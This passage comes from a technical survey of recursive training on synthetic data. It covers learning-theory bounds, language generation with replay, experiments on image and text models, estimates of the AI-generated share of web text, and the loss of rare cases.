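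*When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) uses an earlier bound by Steve Hanneke to show that this fit has expected error at most (21d + 34)/N with N natural examples. Correctly labelled additions can't increase the error, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the sample. After t rounds there are about (1 − α)nt natural examples, so the error is at most of order d/((1 − α)nt) in every round. For intersection-closed classes, this answers Amin and colleagues' open question about the 1/(nt) rate. The learner doesn't need to know α.

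For a threshold on evenly spread points with α = 0.9 and batches of 100, the expected error after 1,000 rounds is about 0.01%. ERM's error can stay forever on the order of its initial value, about 1%.

The method relies on no example being falsely labelled 1. A single such error in the natural data can permanently enlarge the region. So can output from another company's model, or from a model the learner released before it adopted this method. If a class is not intersection-closed, the learner can work in its closure instead, but the closure's VC dimension may be much larger or infinite.

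### Generating new strings

A generative model has to produce new valid examples instead of labels. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a model of this task in 2024, called language generation in the limit. An adversary secretly picks a language, which can be any infinite set of strings, from a known class. Each round, the adversary shows the generator one string from the language, and the generator answers with a string of its own. The generator succeeds if, from some round onwards, every answer is a string in the language that it has not yet seen.

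Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, let the adversary also show any string that the generator has produced before, including invalid ones. They ask whether this makes success harder, for three notions of success:

- **Uniform:** a fixed number of distinct strings is enough for every language in the class.
- **Non-uniform:** the number may depend on the language, but not on which of its strings the adversary shows.
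- **In the limit:** the number may depend on both, but the adversary must eventually show every string in the language.

The table shows where replay is harmless and where it makes generation impossible for some classes that could be generated without it. A class is countable if its languages can be put in a numbered list. In the last row, the generator must release entire languages from the class, and these must eventually lie inside the true language. The adversary may replay any string from any language released earlier.

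| Notion of success | Finite classes | Countable classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Non-uniform | harmless | can prevent success | can prevent success |
| In the limit | harmless | harmless | can prevent success |
| Whole language, in the limit | can prevent success | can prevent success | can prevent success |

The generator can still achieve uniform success by repeating the first string it sees until it has seen the required number of distinct strings. The first string must be valid because there was nothing to replay, and replaying it doesn't add to the count. All the strings counted are therefore valid, so the generator can then use any method that works without replay.

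For non-uniform success, Racca and colleagues give a countable class of languages whose strings are integers. One language contains all the positive integers. For each n, another contains every integer up to n, including 0 and all the negative integers. Without replay, the generator can produce new positive integers until it sees 0 or a negative integer, and new negative integers after that. If the true language is the one with n = 5, it contains only five positive integers, so six distinct strings are always enough to include 0 or a negative integer.

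Replay makes this count unreliable. Suppose a generator is guaranteed to succeed on the positive integers after five distinct strings. The adversary shows 1 to 5, then replays whatever the generator has just produced. To meet the guarantee, the generator must keep producing new positive integers. But the same sequence is also possible if the true language is the one with n = 5 and everything above 5 is an invalid replay. The number of distinct strings keeps growing, so it eventually passes whatever number is supposed to guarantee success on that language. The generator would then have to produce new strings that belong to both languages, which is impossible because they share only 1 to 5, and those have all appeared.

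Success in the limit is still possible for this class. The generator never produces 0, so if 0 appears, it must be a natural string. The generator produces new positive integers until 0 appears, and new negative ones afterwards. If 0 is in the language, the adversary must eventually show it but can wait arbitrarily long, so no fixed number of strings is enough. Racca and colleagues' algorithm for countable classes, Witness Protection, extends this idea by holding back strings that distinguish between the remaining candidate languages. Success in the limit is not always possible for uncountable classes, and in their counterexample a single replayed string prevents it.

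Four languages are enough to defeat a generator that must release whole languages. Two consist of 0, the negative integers, and either 1 or 2. The other two consist of 0, the positive integers, and either −1 or −2. The adversary first shows 0, which is in all four. If the generator releases the negative integers with 0 and 1, the adversary shows −1 and −2 and then all the positive integers. The true language could be either of the two mostly positive ones, because either −1 or −2 may be a replay. The generator has no safe choice, because no language in the class is contained in both. The other first releases fail in the same way.

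Random mixing removes both difficulties if the natural strings are independent draws that give every string in the language a positive probability. In the class with the positive integers, 0 eventually appears with probability one if it is in the language. If 0 makes up 1% of natural strings and α is 0.9, it takes 1,000 strings on average to appear. With the four languages, if only the latest release can return, the generator can release the positive integers together with 0 and −1, then wait for −2. If −2 appears, it must be natural, so the release was wrong.

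## How closely real training matches these models

The convergence theorems for random mixing assume that the learner fits its pool exactly and then samples faithfully from the fit. Neural networks do both only approximately. In image experiments, the main predictions about the synthetic share still hold, with one notable exception. The results for text depend heavily on how the synthetic text was made.

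### An image generator over nine rounds

Turgeman and Tirer ran the accumulating loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 natural images, then added 5,000 images in each of eight further rounds. A fixed share α of each new batch came from the latest model, and training treated all the images alike.

They scored the models by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. The FID fits one Gaussian to features of the generated images and another to features of natural test images, then measures the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians. The last column of the table gives the score of a model trained only on the natural images in the final pool.

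| Synthetic share α | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 9 | Natural images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.75 | 33.8 | 27.0 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 33.8 | at least 33.8 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Most of these results agree with the theory. The model improved on its first score whenever the share of generated images, α, was below 1, but it improved less as the share grew. With no new natural images, the score got worse, though more slowly towards the end. Removing the generated images would have gained about 3 points at α = 0.25 and more than 13 at α = 0.75, as expected if detection matters most when α is above one half.

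The exception is α = 0.75, where the model stopped improving. Its score was no better after round 9 than after round 3, although the number of natural images in the pool had doubled from 7,500 to 15,000. According to the recursion for means, the squared error should have fallen by about a quarter over those rounds. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method or small model may be responsible. For this share alone, they also changed the method from round 4 onwards, continuing to train the previous model at a much lower learning rate instead of starting from scratch.

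Another possible cause is a mismatch between the fitted distribution and the samples. For a mean, such a mismatch leaves a permanent bias that is nine times as large at α = 0.75 as at α = 0.25. The experiment used one random seed per share and only nine rounds, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Early tests with a fixed source

Dohmatob and colleagues proved that a fixed synthetic source leaves a permanent error in regression, and in 2024 they tested whether the same holds for neural networks. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with some labels produced by another two-layer network with random noise added. With a larger share of synthetic labels, the test error fell more slowly as data was added and eventually levelled off. When all the labels were synthetic, larger networks did worse than smaller ones.

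The language experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues is less conclusive. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on simple children's stories, had it write new stories from the same prompts, and trained further models on mixtures of the two. Even a moderate share of synthetic stories delayed the improvement from more data. They expected a plateau to follow, but the results showed only the delay. The "original" stories were also synthetic, since a larger language model had written them.

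They also compared models with 12, 18 and 24 layers, all trained only on synthetic stories. The deeper models did better below about 10 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) and worse above 30 billion. This fits the idea that a larger model can learn more of its source's mistakes, but the models were tiny by today's standards.

### Rephrased text and invented textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran a much larger test. They trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, using mixtures of web text and text from a fixed 7-billion-parameter model. The two main kinds of generated text were web documents rephrased as clear encyclopaedic prose or as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters written from keywords.

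The table compares each mixture with web text alone, for models with a billion parameters.

| Synthetic text | One third of the data | Two thirds | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased documents | better | better, by a similar amount | no clear gain |
| Textbook chapters | better after about 20 billion tokens | worse | much worse |

With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. A larger generator did not always help. An 8-billion-parameter model produced more useful rephrasings than a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion.

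These results are consistent with the theorem about fixed sources, which measures error on the distribution that supplies the natural data. Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages but tested on selected other sources, including Wikipedia. Web text is also biased for that test, so adding a second source with different biases can offset some of the error. Suppose the two biases are orthogonal, with squared sizes of 3 for web text and 7 for rephrased text. A mixture with 30% rephrased text then has a squared bias of 0.7² × 3 + 0.3² × 7 = 2.1, lower than either source alone.

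The data only partly support this explanation. Kang and colleagues found that web text matched the test sets' word frequencies most closely, yet it did not give the best models. The offsetting biases would therefore have to lie in something other than word frequencies. The study also covers only one round of training, so it provides no evidence about what happens when the resulting models generate the next corpus.

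### How much new web text is machine-made

The theory depends on the synthetic share of new data, but the most careful recent estimate covers all existing web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of two AI-text detectors. They estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

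*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found only 10% in July 2026. The researchers used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but counted flagged pages without correcting for detector errors. They also looked only at English pages, but that can't explain the lower figure, because Visokay and colleagues find AI text to be more common on English pages than on others.

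Several studies have tried to measure new content directly:

- Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample.
- Dolezal and colleagues classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026).
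- The firm Graphite found roughly equal numbers of AI-generated and human-written articles among those published since November 2024, as reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).
- An older audit, which Dmitriev and colleagues cite, put the share at 37–39% on Medium and Quora in October 2024.

These figures put α between a third and a half. The growth in the total AI share gives a rough check. If half of all pages are replaced each year, and about 20% of the pages that disappear are AI-generated, then a rise of 8.1 points requires an AI share of about 36% among the new pages. If only a quarter are replaced, it requires 52%. The estimate is close to one half, where the theory changes, so a plausible error in either direction matters. At α = 0.35, an accumulating learner needs 3.3 times as much data as it would with natural data alone, while above one half its convergence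 rate gets worse.

The share also varies between parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on about one in ten .com pages but only one in a hundred .edu or .gov pages. This variation matters for classifiers because they can keep a mistake wherever synthetic labels form a local majority. However, the surveys do not show whether AI text is concentrated on the topics where models are most often wrong.

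### Old data, detection and shared errors

Public training corpora look more like the accumulating loop than the replacing one. FineWeb, a large corpus of web text, pools Common Crawl's monthly archives up to June 2025, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026).

The assumption that the learner can't tell which examples are synthetic is also realistic, though somewhat too strong. Detectors can estimate the AI share of a large collection, because known error rates can be corrected for on average, but sorting individual documents is harder. On a multilingual benchmark, one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the non-English AI text. If 60% of new text in some language were synthetic, a filter with that catch rate would lower the share only to 56%, even if it never removed a natural document.

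Quality filters do not solve the problem either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tracked pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. One such page got into FineWeb, whose language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. The paper's reproduction of FineWeb's filters let through only 3% of the archived maze pages, but it did not separate the nonsense from clean text of the same kind.

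*SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier experiments on model collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists watermarks among the proposed remedies, but they would help only with models whose developers add them.

The assumption that errors are independent, with fresh sampling noise in each batch, is harder to defend. *Break Step* (2026) concerns recursive training in which the same noise returns. Ordinary software can cause this. The paper cites a proposed fix, still open in September 2026, that would make a program for running language models give each parallel sample its own random seed. If a fully synthetic, accumulating loop repeated exactly the same error in every batch average, its total error after 100 rounds would be 5.2 times that of the first model, compared with at most 1.28 times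 for independent noise.

Different companies' models can also share errors. If ten models supply equal amounts of text and each has an independent error of typical size b, their average is off by about 0.32b. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 0.74b, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71b. Models trained on much the same web text probably share many errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models become more fragile when their synthetic data come from a few sources instead of many. This suggests that errors are at least partly independent, but it does not measure how independent they are.

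### Edited, ranked and verified outputs

All the convergence results treat a synthetic example as a raw sample from a model, but much published machine text has been filtered or edited. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that people or institutions select which outputs persist, and that these outputs become training data. An editor who corrects a false statement adds information the model did not have, and so does a programmer who publishes only code that runs.

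A simple extension of the classifier theory shows how much verification can help. Suppose a checker keeps a fraction a of correct labels and a fraction b of wrong ones, without knowing where any of them came from. Where the last model is wrong, correct labels are in the majority among those that remain when

αb < (1 − α)a.

If this holds wherever the model is wrong, ERM converges even when α is above one half. A checker that keeps all the correct labels has to remove only a third of the wrong ones at α = 0.6, but eight out of nine at α = 0.9. A filter that removes synthetic data also discards correct synthetic labels, whereas the checker can keep them all.

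But the checker has to be able to recognise the model's mistakes. A second model with the same blind spots would be as likely to keep a wrong label as a right one at those points, so b would equal a and the threshold would return to one half. Running a program or checking a proof gives evidence that is much more independent of the model.

Selection by popularity has a different effect, because what people prefer may differ from what is typical or true. In the earlier example, the true mean is 10. If natural values have a standard deviation of 2, which the learner knows, and people publish only the higher half of each model's samples, the published samples average 1.6 above the fitted mean. At α = 0.5, an accumulating learner then converges to 11.6. This is a permanent error if the goal is to estimate the natural distribution, but it may be exactly what the developer wants if higher values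 are better answers.

Kang and colleagues' comparison gives some experimental support for the value of added information. The same generator wrote both the rephrased documents, each based on a complete natural text, and the textbooks, which were based on keywords. The rephrased documents were far more useful for training. The two kinds also differ in style and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the natural content, but it suggests that a web page counted as "AI-edited" may be much less harmful than one a model invented.

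Curation can also focus on the skills a model is about to lose. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) studies a model that learns from instructions it wrote itself, and traces the loss of performance to shrinking coverage of less common skills. Its method uses an uncertainty score to select examples near the limit of what the model knows. This can counteract repeated training's bias towards familiar material, but uncertainty alone is not enough to tell whether an answer is correct.

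### What happens to rare cases

In the three-point counterexample, ERM keeps a mistake at a point so rare that the first batch often misses it. The closest recent experiment is in Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, although it studies image generators instead of classifiers. Their training sets contain 128 images of T-shirts and bags from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. In each of six rounds, they mix fresh natural images with output from the latest model and discard everything older.

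An image counts as a typical bag if a separate classifier scores it at least as high as the median real bag. A run fails if the model's share of typical bags ends up below half of the true share. Some runs also add noise to the compressed codes from which the generator produces the returned images. The table gives the failure rates when 20% of the natural images are bags.

| Synthetic share | No added noise | With added noise |
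|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | not tested | 7.8% |
| 43.8% | 8.9% | 35.4% |
| 93.8% | 42.2% | not tested |

A synthetic share below one half did not protect the typical bags once the feedback was noisy. With 43.8% synthetic data and noise, typical bags had fallen to 57% of their true share after six rounds, compared with 82% without noise. The usual way of monitoring would have missed this damage, because the model still produced bags more than 20% of the time. The noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier counted as bags, while making real-looking bags less typical.

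Failures were more common for rarer classes. When bags made up between 1.25% and 12.5% of the natural images, the failure rate exceeded 20% in 15 of 16 settings, even without added noise. At 1.25%, a first batch of 128 images has a 20% chance of containing no bags.

This confirms that rare cases are fragile, but not that mistakes about them are permanent. The learner discards its old data and keeps receiving natural images, so a run can recover. The pools are also tiny, and larger batches would remove much of the danger for a class with a fixed frequency. But language contains facts and expressions of every frequency, so some will appear only once or not at all in a batch of any size.

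Common ways of generating and cleaning text add to the problem by removing rare cases. Xie and Hu note that settings that favour likely words remove rare events from a language model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which filtering against local reference data removed rare modes more often than common ones.

Suppose that a generator produces a rare expression at only half the frequency its model has learned. An accumulating learner's estimate then converges to

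(1 − α)/(1 − α/2)

times the true frequency. This is 75% at α = 0.4 but only 18% at α = 0.9. The natural data keep the expression from disappearing, but more rounds do not restore its true frequency.
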